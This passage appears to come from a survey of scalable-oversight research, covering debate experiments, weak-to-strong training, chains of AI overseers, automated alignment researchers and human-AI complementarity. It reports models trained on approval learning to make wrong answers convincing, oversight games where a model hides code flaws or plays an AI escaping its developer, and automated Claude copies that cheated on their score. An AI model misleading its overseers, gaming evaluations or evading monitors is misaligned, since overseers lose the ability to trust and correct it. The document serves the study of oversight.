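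In 2026, Carro and colleagues used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 participants. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Roughly half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. As in the COVID-19 study, debate improved people's accuracy and a single adviser did not. Accuracy was 51% before the adviser's session and 49% after it. After a debate it was 58%, which is still not much better than guessing.

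Groups did better than individuals. When the researchers pooled several judges' verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% before the debates to 65% afterwards. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Pooling helps only when individual judges are right more than half the time, and debate raised these judges above that level.

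Carro and colleagues used the same model as debater and adviser throughout, so their results with people don't show what a stronger debater would do.

### Training a model to win approval

In all of these experiments, the model stayed the same while people judged it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge models before and after training on a stand-in for human approval. For questions about stories, the stand-in was either a reward model built for the task or a general one. For programming problems, they rewarded the model for any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

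They then hired 35 people to judge the answers about stories, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges could read the story or run the program. After training, the models were hardly any more likely to be right, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The judges also accepted more of the wrong answers:

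| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Stories, general reward model | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% |

The people judging the trained models tried at least as hard. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the wrong programs were now harder to read and often passed all the students' tests. On the stories, the model became better at making up evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer.

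In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the training code and concluded that major bugs had made the setup unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. In the story task, the software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could earn more reward only by making its answers more convincing.

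Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three setups, the story task with the general reward model. With the bugs fixed and a newer model, training greatly improved the answers and didn't teach the model to mislead. They also raise problems with the other two setups but didn't rerun them. They don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

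The measurements of people are still some evidence, because the judges did accept more of the trained models' wrong answers. But it is now in doubt whether ordinary training would produce such models. The results fit the narrower claim that a model learns to make wrong answers convincing when it is rewarded for approval and can't find the right ones. A superhuman system would be in that position less often than a weak model, but it could still happen on problems at the limit of its ability, where people would be least likely to notice the errors.

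### Which results give a direction

Only some of these findings predict what will happen as the capability gap grows. The safest prediction is that people's own knowledge will add less and less, because this only requires models to keep learning things that people know. People will probably also catch fewer contradictions as models become more consistent, though none of these experiments measured this across a series of models.

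The prediction that debate will improve and single advisers will become more dangerous is supported by better measurements, but those came from an AI judge. Wen and colleagues used human judges to compare two versions of a model, but the versions differed in training and were about equally good at the task. Recchia and colleagues kept the model's accuracy at 75%. People would have even more reason to believe a model that is right 99% of the time, so they might well drift further towards wrong answers, but this is a guess.

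The accuracy figures themselves give only a level for one model, one task and one group of people. The four studies that compared debate with a single adviser show how much the level can vary:

| Study | Debaters | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
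| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

Accuracy after a debate ranges from 58% to 88%. The study with the lowest accuracy used the strongest model, but it also had a harder subject, no verified quotations, and judges chosen partly for their false beliefs, so the table doesn't show that debate gets worse as models improve. The accuracy of confident judges also varied. Among those who were at least 75% confident, 94% were right in Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, but only 74% were right in the debates about new technology.

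The advantage of debate over a single adviser is much steadier, at 9 or 10 points in all four studies. Irving and Askell guessed that findings about formats would outlast accuracy figures, and so far that has held up fairly well across different debaters and subjects. The results agree so closely partly by luck, since each difference is uncertain by several points. Michael and colleagues also found no advantage for debate in a smaller comparison with GPT-4 as both debater and adviser.

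The adviser in these studies argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it does no better than chance. A real system would normally give its best answer, and a person could do very well just by accepting it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any oversight method did better than people who were only shown a leading model's preferred answer.

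## Experiments in which models replace the human judge

If people add little to a leading model's own answer, a developer could let another model do the judging. By Lambert's figures, an AI judge costs less than a hundredth as much as a human rater, and it doesn't lose interest after fifty requests. AI judges also get more accurate with each new model, while human raters improve little. Each generation of models could help check the next, so no overseer would have to judge a system far more capable than itself. The pharmacist would only have to trust a model slightly better than she is, which would check a model slightly better than that, and so on up to the superhuman dosing program. If each of these checks were reliable, her own skill at judging would soon stop mattering.

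### From ten principles to an automated researcher

Anthropic took an early step in this direction in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without asking anyone to label answers as harmful. They wrote about ten principles, which they called a constitution, and trained the model in two stages:

1. A model that was already helpful answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies. It criticised each answer in the light of one of the principles and rewrote it, often several times. The team then trained the model on the rewritten answers.
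2. The new model wrote pairs of answers, and an AI judge picked the one that better fitted a principle. The team trained a reward model on these choices and used it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

Crowd workers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that Anthropic had trained on human labels for harm. The AI judge had replaced people in labelling harm, but people still labelled helpfulness and provided the evidence that the judge worked well. Bai and colleagues thought AI supervision could work for more powerful systems if the supervisor's abilities kept pace with the system's and the supervisor stayed aligned with human goals. They warned that AI supervision could also hide how decisions are made. Their long-term aim was to make human supervision as effective as possible, not to remove it.

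A few months earlier, OpenAI had published a more ambitious plan, *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike and two colleagues. The plan begins with models that help people evaluate other models. In one experiment, people found 50% more flaws in a model's summaries when they could read the model's criticisms of its own work. In later stages, AI systems would do the alignment research and human researchers would mostly review it. OpenAI expected this to work because it believed that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", which Leike repeated in an interview with 80,000 Hours. It also warned that AI assistance could amplify subtle biases in the assistant.

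In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called this a more modest goal than solving every alignment problem, since the system would only have to make more progress on alignment than people can. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the plan a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far and set a four-year deadline. The first step would be to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability.

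Leike later moved to Anthropic, where models have taken over some of this work. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he reports that Claude does most of the reading of model transcripts. He describes the best overall measure of alignment he knows of as very imperfect. In it, one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving, and an AI judge scores what happens.

### A weak model in place of the human supervisor

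Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI that included Leike, scored their experiments with weak supervisors and strong students by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 90% right if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% right after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points in the gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct answers.

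A student can outdo its teacher in this way because it already knows a lot about the subject and uses the labels mainly to identify the task. How well this works should depend on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose the pharmacist labels 1,000 prescriptions as safe or unsafe and gets 100 wrong. If her mistakes are scattered, a model that knows pharmacology will probably learn the correct rule, because no other rule that simple fits her labels as well. But if all 100 come from one false belief about one drug, the model can learn that belief too. In their first experiments on this question, Burns and colleagues found that students did better when the teacher's errors were harder to imitate.

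The results varied widely by task. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but sometimes more than 40% when the gap was small. Students did worst at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, usually recovering only about 10%. This task is the closest to the work of human raters, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

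They also tried a training rule that rewards the student for keeping its confident answers when the labels contradict them. When the gap between supervisor and student was widest, this rule raised the typical PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Another experiment tested whether each generation of models can train the next. A small model labelled data for a slightly larger one, which labelled data for a larger one still. This helped on chess, where models learned well from slightly smaller models but badly from much smaller ones. It helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all on human preferences.

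Burns and colleagues also tested the two differences from human supervision that they had acknowledged. The first concerns copying the supervisor's errors, and the second concerns learning from skilled people's writing. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, but this trend might not hold with a human teacher, because language models get far more practice at predicting people than at predicting small models. To test the second difference, they used an image model that had never seen a label, and it still did much better than its weak teacher.

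They left out the reinforcement learning step, so no model had the chance to learn to exploit its supervisor's mistakes. They also suggested checking the whole approach with a human-participant study, in which eight- or nine-year-old children would supervise the strongest models, to see whether the results looked similar.

### Weak judges and strong debaters

In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor only provides labels. Scalable oversight also gives the supervisor help, and researchers have tested this with model judges too. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) reports experiments with nine sets of questions and about five million model calls. Gemini Pro 1.5 acted as debater or single adviser, and the judges were three weaker models and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

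Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task when the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues think this adviser is probably easy to beat, so they also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. When the judge couldn't see the article a question was about, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though letting it read the article would have helped more. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, debate made little difference. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear change, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse.

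The pharmacist reviewing the new dosing program is closer to the second situation, but most of the encouraging results from debate experiments with people come from the first.

Kenton and colleagues also tested an adviser that argues for the answer it would give itself, which was right for 71% to 88% of the questions, depending on the type of task. The judges accepted its answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Training a model on the verdicts of judges who hear only one adviser could therefore reinforce the model's existing mistakes. Adding an opponent led the judges to reject many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

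In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that weak model judges were right only 49.2% of the time when two stronger models debated expert-level questions. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the stronger models worked together to find exactly where they disagreed and could change their answers. The study covered only cases where at least one of the two started with the right answer, and it assumed that both were honest.

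They also showed that when the two models usually reach agreement, the result depends much more on the models than on the judge. Their method therefore improves the judge's score partly by leaving the judge less to decide. That could work well with honest models, but the pharmacist would have little protection if both models made the same mistake about the biology or tried to mislead her.

### Oversight across a measured gap

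Engels and colleagues tried to work out how often oversight would succeed across a gap of a given size. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If an overseer's rating is below its opponent's by some gap, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

so an overseer 400 points behind should win about 9% of the time. The researchers gave each model a general rating, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and separate ratings for how well it played overseer and opponent in each of four games. Then they estimated how the game ratings rise with the general one.

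In Mafia, five villagers try to find the killer among them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, a model plays an AI trying to escape from the company that built it, and a monitor tries to stop it. The fourth game is debate, where the judge is the overseer.

Engels and colleagues used these estimates to study the chain in which each generation checks the next. They assumed that every link has to hold, and they chose the number of links that gave the best overall chance. For a system 400 points above the first overseer in general rating, they estimated:

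| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses at random wins half of all debates, so even the best of these figures is hardly better than chance. The figures generally fall further as the system gets stronger.

A simplified calculation shows when a chain helps. Suppose skill at a game rises point for point with general ability, and an overseer and opponent of equal ability are evenly matched. Overseeing an opponent 400 points more able in a single step then succeeds about 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, so both succeed only about 6% of the time, which is worse than the single step. If the game instead favours the overseer by 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, while two steps succeed 76% of the time each, or about 58% together.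 Dividing the same gap into three steps lowers this to about 56%.

A chain of AI overseers therefore helps only if checking is easier than cheating at each link. OpenAI made a similar assumption about alignment research in 2022. The calculation also relies on the links being independent, and Engels and colleagues point out that errors could build up or cancel out if one step depends on another.

Their percentages are less reliable than the reasoning about chains. The models cheated because their instructions told them to, and many of the hidden flaws in Backdoor Code would have been obvious to a person. Stronger models did better as the opponent in that game mainly because their altered programs more often worked as planned. Among the flaws that worked, the overseer was no more likely to miss those written by stronger models.

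### Nine copies of Claude do the research

By 2026, models could do some of the research that OpenAI had hoped to automate. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong training. Each had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that returned the PGR of any method it tried. The researchers gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point, because without one, the copies settled on similar ideas and made less progress.

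Two human researchers had already spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work, and reached a PGR of 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, with 800 hours of combined work and at a cost of about $18,000. On tasks they had not worked on, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human researchers' score. Their second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse.

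These experiments used two small open models. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its regular training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks this may be because it tried only one idea and used a simple scoring method. It also warns that automated researchers tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. Researchers who doubt that human studies transfer have the same reason to be careful with these experiments, because the result did not transfer from one pair of models to another.

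Some of the copies also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to evaluate and read the results. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entries. Anthropic concluded that automated research will need evaluations the AI can't tamper with, and people to inspect both results and methods.

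Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the study, that automating this kind of research is already practical. That seems right for problems that have a reliable score. In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set automated researchers to work on ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and largely preserved the models' abilities.

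In both studies, models replaced the people who think of methods and try them out. The PGR study still needed correct answers to compute its scores and people to notice when a score was misleading. Anthropic expects that evaluating research, rather than producing ideas, could become the main bottleneck.

### Does a weak model fail the way a person does?

Model judges are useful substitutes for people only if they react to help and deception roughly as people do. They seem to in one respect, since *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments in which both people and models judge less accurately after hearing a single adviser who is wrong half the time than after hearing a debate.

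Model judges also differ from human judges in other ways. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people correct their judgements but didn't help weaker AI models. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their model judges did badly partly because developers train models to answer questions directly and give them little practice at judging debates. If so, some of the poor results reflect that training and may not apply to people. In the same study, telling the judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues guess that the weaker judges relied on their own reasoning over the better reasoning they were shown.

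AI judges may also favour answers from their own family of models, a bias with no exact equivalent in people. Kenton and colleagues suggest this as one reason why Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than expected. Experiments with AI judges also won't show what happens when a tired pharmacist approves her sixtieth request of the afternoon. They are probably more useful for comparing oversight methods than for finding the mistakes people will make with them.

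Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared AI judges with people directly. On one set of questions, about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages, three people and five models rated the same answers. The researchers calculated how closely the ratings went together, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| What they rated | Two people | Two AI judges | A person and an AI judge |
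|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer met the task's requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer made things up | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The researchers count only the first row as objective, since a rater can check the requirements. In that row, AI judges agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other. In the other two rows, AI judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. Someone who saw only the agreement among the AI judges might conclude that they were as reliable as a human panel.

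Averaging ratings from more AI judges didn't solve the problem, because the average moved towards the view the models shared. Further training on human ratings led some AI judges to use more of the rating scale, but barely brought their ratings closer to people's.

These figures don't show that the people were right. People agreed with each other only weakly, and on some answers the AI judges may have noticed something the people missed. But agreement among AI judges can't settle who is right, because they may share a blind spot.

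### When the evidence shares a mistake

Blind spots like these are central to an argument from UK AISI against handing alignment research to AI. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the research could convince a company that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AIs doing it aren't trying to sabotage anything.

Before a company releases a new system, or lets it take over more of the research, someone has to estimate how likely it is to be secretly pursuing goals of its own. Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment. Researchers can't measure the risk directly by giving the system a chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and decide how much they can infer about the new system from each result.

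Bowkis and colleagues call such decisions fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks with no clear standard of success, on which experts may reasonably disagree. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people misjudge in a consistent direction. Training AI researchers on human approval would again favour the mistakes that people miss. AI researchers may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested.

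The overall assessment can be too confident even if every study is sound within its stated uncertainty. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss an unsafe system 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. But suppose 10% of unsafe systems have a fault that none of the reviewers can see, and the reviewers miss the others independently, at a rate that keeps each reviewer's overall miss rate at 20%. All three then miss an unsafe system about 10% of the time. Adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot wouldn't bring that below 10%, but anyone who assumed independence would calculate a risk close to zero.

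Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all seem to show that a system is safe but depend on the same unproven theory of how models behave. Human researchers also share assumptions, but AIs doing research may share more of them, because many will be copies of one model or will have had similar training. They can also produce far more papers, which makes the connections between papers harder to trace.

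Later experiments usually expose mistakes that scientists share, but a company might discover a shared mistake about alignment only after releasing the system. Scalable oversight could help by breaking the assessment of a system into easier questions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect some of these to still require judgements on which human experts disagree, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. They also think existing methods, including debate, don't combine uncertain answers well when those answers depend on each other.

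### How supporters of automation reply

Leike concedes part of this, reporting that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 even though its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of the year. But he thinks automation can achieve a lot without them. Researchers can already measure progress in several areas, using PGR for weak-to-strong training and automated audits for finished models. Elsewhere, they could write a scoring guide and improve it until the AIs doing the research can no longer easily game it. They could also have models try many ideas, keep the promising ones and replicate the most interesting results many times.

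Repeating an experiment helps if the first result was a fluke, but it helps much less if an assumption was mistaken, because every repetition relies on the same assumption. Using models from different companies might help more, but in the study of Indian languages, the five model judges each came from a different company and still all made a judgment that people didn't share.

Anthropic's more direct answer to the problem of fuzzy tasks is that if automated researchers find weak-to-strong methods that work across many subjects, developers could use those methods to train the automated researchers to evaluate fuzzy work too. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly hopes that AI can first do a large amount of easily checked research, which would help people automate the conceptual part safely. He thinks this has "a real shot" at success but also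 finds failure plausible. The drop from 0.94 in mathematics to 0.47 in coding, and the lack of a clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4, suggest that the methods don't yet carry over reliably enough for Anthropic's plan.

Leike also argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves, but only build an AI researcher that is about as good as they are and trustworthy enough to take over. He expects people to be able to understand its work because alignment research is their own field. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about superhuman arguments, but it depends on people judging that first researcher correctly. If they miss a consistent error in its work, the systems it aligns may inherit that error.

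Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could test how well people do this. In one, a form of sandwiching, non-experts would use AI help to review research. In another, they would work with AI agents in differently organised teams, on problems that researchers have solved but the models haven't seen, to find out which arrangements lead to the right result.

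## Whether human judgement helps when the AI judge is more accurate

A developer with a good AI judge could also keep its human raters and let them overrule the AI where they know better. The benefit depends more on how often the raters are right when the AI is wrong than on their overall accuracy. Raters who get 60% of questions right could be very useful alongside an AI that gets 90% right if they know the answers to the other 10%, but they add nothing if they get those wrong too.

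### The most that people can add

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured the share of questions that people get right and the AI gets wrong, which they call the opportunity, and the share that the AI gets right and people get wrong, which they call the risk. They had 416 people answer 3,957 questions of kinds that come up in oversight. In one set, raters decided whether a household robot should carry out an order or refuse it. In another, they decided whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict.

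Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 65.3% of the questions right and people got 62.5%, but they often failed on different ones:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew which of the two answers to believe would be right 78.0% of the time (65.3% + 12.7%). No method of choosing between the answers could do better, because both are wrong in the remaining 22% of cases.

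People can improve on an AI judge's accuracy only by correcting its errors, so the improvement can't exceed its error rate. They can add at most 10 percentage points to a judge that is right 90% of the time, and at most 1 point to one that is right 99% of the time. Giving people more training, better tools or extra time can't raise this limit. The limit follows from arithmetic, so it applies to a superhuman judge without further experiments, as long as the questions have right answers.

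People will usually fall well short of the limit. In this study, they knew the answer to about 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Suppose the AI improves on the same questions, while people still get 62.5% right overall and still know 37% of whatever the AI gets wrong. The first row below comes from the study, and the other two follow from this assumption:

| AI's accuracy | People right, AI wrong | AI right, people wrong | When only one side is right, how often it is the people |
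|---|---|---|---|
| 65.3% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 45% |
| 90% | 3.7% | 31.2% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 36.9% | 1% |

If people overruled the AI in every dispute in the last row, they would introduce about a hundred errors for each one they corrected. The assumption probably overstates how well people would do, because the errors a very accurate AI still makes are likely to be on questions that people also find hard. A developer with such an accurate judge would therefore need a very reliable way to tell when people should overrule it.

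A more accurate AI judge leaves people fewer mistakes to correct, but correcting them can still be worthwhile because a few could account for most of the harm. An AI judge that reviews ten million commands a day and is right 99.9% of the time makes 10,000 mistakes a day. One of them might be approving a command that deletes every prescription in the hospital, which a measure of accuracy would count the same as blocking a harmless command.

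### Earlier experiments with weaker AI

Researchers had seen signs of this problem before language models became good judges. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

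This loss averaged 0.23 on the Hedges' g scale, which divides a difference in performance by how much performance normally varies. The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, working together did 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI was better, adding people made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

One team in the sample ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. When telling birds apart, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, below the 73% the AI reached alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, someone overseeing a superhuman system would generally know less than the system and also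 be worse at recognising the cases in which she knows more.

In more than 95% of the combined systems in these experiments, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its input. That person could overrule the AI when it was right. If people were consulted only when there was a specific reason to ask them, they couldn't overrule the AI's correct answers in the other cases. The losses are therefore evidence against having people make every final decision, but weaker evidence against consulting them only on selected cases.

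The participants also had little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 106 experiments and found that only 10 had conditions where participants learned the right answer after each case. When the AI explained itself, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone if participants got this feedback (g = 0.30, though the estimate is uncertain), and did worse than the better of the two if they didn't (g = −0.31).

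None of those experiments directly compared people with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. If feedback is the cause, it is more likely to help people oversee today's systems than superhuman ones, because giving feedback requires knowing the correct answers. The pharmacist could practise on old prescriptions whose outcomes she can look up, but she would have to assume that the AI fails on new drugs in the same way as on old ones.

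OpenAI tried combining people with a stronger AI critic in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to write reviews pointing out mistakes in code. They paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, so they knew what a good review should mention. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, who typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

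Other reviewers started from CriticGPT's review and edited it. Their reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented ones. The reviewers mainly filtered the model's comments, deleting them more often than they added their own. Counting only the bugs caught would miss this benefit, which matters because each false alarm wastes a programmer's time and trying to fix it might break working code.

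### Asking people only when the AI is unsure

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested the alternative to giving people the last word. The Google DeepMind team used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Careful raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

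The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. The researchers therefore used the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest. This raised accuracy by about 11 points on 15% of the sentences, which increased overall accuracy by 1.6 points to 89.3%.

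Then the researchers tried to help people with the difficult sentences, even though the help came from an AI judge that was less accurate than they were on those sentences. They divided raters into ten groups. One worked without the AI's help, and the others saw different parts of its work. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right and significantly worse when it was wrong. Showing raters two arguments, one for each verdict, avoided that harm but didn't improve their accuracy, perhaps because there was so much text that they ignored it.

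The most successful method showed raters the AI's search results and quotations but not its reasoning or verdict, so they had to decide for themselves what the evidence meant. When the AI was right, this help raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the AI was wrong, they did about as well with help as without it (64.0% with, 61.5% without). In a larger round with this kind of help, the raters' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

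Some of these gains are probably overstated. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it gave nearly the best result on the same sentences, so it might work less well on new ones. Raters from earlier rounds could also take part in the larger round, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have helped them.

With practice, individual raters working alone improved from 75.1% accuracy to 82.7% in a later round. Using their unassisted verdicts on the difficult sentences gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%. Practice alone could therefore account for perhaps half of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%, though the rounds also differed in how many people rated each sentence. Seeing the evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate than working alone (p = 0.004).

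This complicates Irving and Askell's argument that findings about people would last because the judge would stay the same while the AI changed. Here the AI and the task stayed the same, but the finding about which kind of help works best no longer held after a few rounds of practice. The more general finding, that people could improve on the AI where it was unsure, still held. Jain and colleagues call complementarity "a moving target" and argue that researchers will need methods they can repeat as both sides improve. On that view, part of what carries over to later systems is the experimental procedure, which researchers could repeat with each new judge.

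### More tasks and much smaller gains

Fact-checking suits this approach because people can search the web and the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested the approach more widely, comparing more than 420 people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about specialist knowledge, long documents, checkable facts, and deception. On the 952 questions they kept for the final test, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between them was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 points more than the model alone.

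People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always picking the right answer when either had it would have given about 78% accuracy. The rules missed nearly all of this possible gain because they relied on confidence, and the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the deception questions, its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. The rules used the model's answer for at least 93% of all questions.

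Even the 0.4-point gain may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues calculate that a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting a true gain that small. The raters also weren't experts, which matters for questions meant for graduate students in physics or chemistry.

Helping the raters led to the same difficulty as in the fact-checking study. For questions where the model's confidence was lowest, some raters saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But about two-thirds of the improvement came from the minority of questions the model had answered correctly, where their accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On the questions it had answered wrongly, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

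Other raters answered smaller questions into which the model had divided the task. This approach, which underlies much of scalable oversight, helped with reading long stories and looking up facts but didn't help at all with detecting deception. When the task was to judge a conversation in which an assistant offered gardening advice, the model wrote questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The raters could have answered them all correctly without getting any closer to a verdict. An overseer who lets an AI break down a problem is therefore also trusting it to choose questions that help solve that problem.

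Shi and colleagues then focused on safety tasks and adapted both kinds of help. In one condition, raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. Neither changed people's overall accuracy much. Accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the divided questions.

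With the AI's help, people did much worse on the questions that it got wrong. They answered 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong correctly without help, but only 20.6% with Sonnet's three suggestions. For Gemini, the figures were 36.2% and 21.8%. People made up for this by doing better on the questions that the AI got right, where their judgement was least needed. Sonnet's help reduced the share of all questions that people got right and Sonnet got wrong from 12.7% to about 7%. Even someone who always chose the right answer when either the person or Sonnet had it would therefore have dropped from 78% accuracy to about 72%.

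When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong, offering alternatives did not protect people from the mistake, even if one of the alternatives was right. In such cases, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of deception questions. They couldn't see which answer was ranked first, so they weren't simply deferring to the ranking. Perhaps Sonnet's justification for its top-ranked answer was more convincing.

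Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people to them at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. The fact-checking study mostly avoided this problem. The assistants in Shi and colleagues' studies also couldn't search the web, although the AI judges could for two sets of factual questions. That may explain why Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26 points on one of those sets. Still, Jain and colleagues and Xu and colleagues also found that showing people an AI's answers helps mainly when the AI is right. Since three studies with different models found this, it is reasonable to expect the same with a more capable judge, whose justifications would probably be even better.

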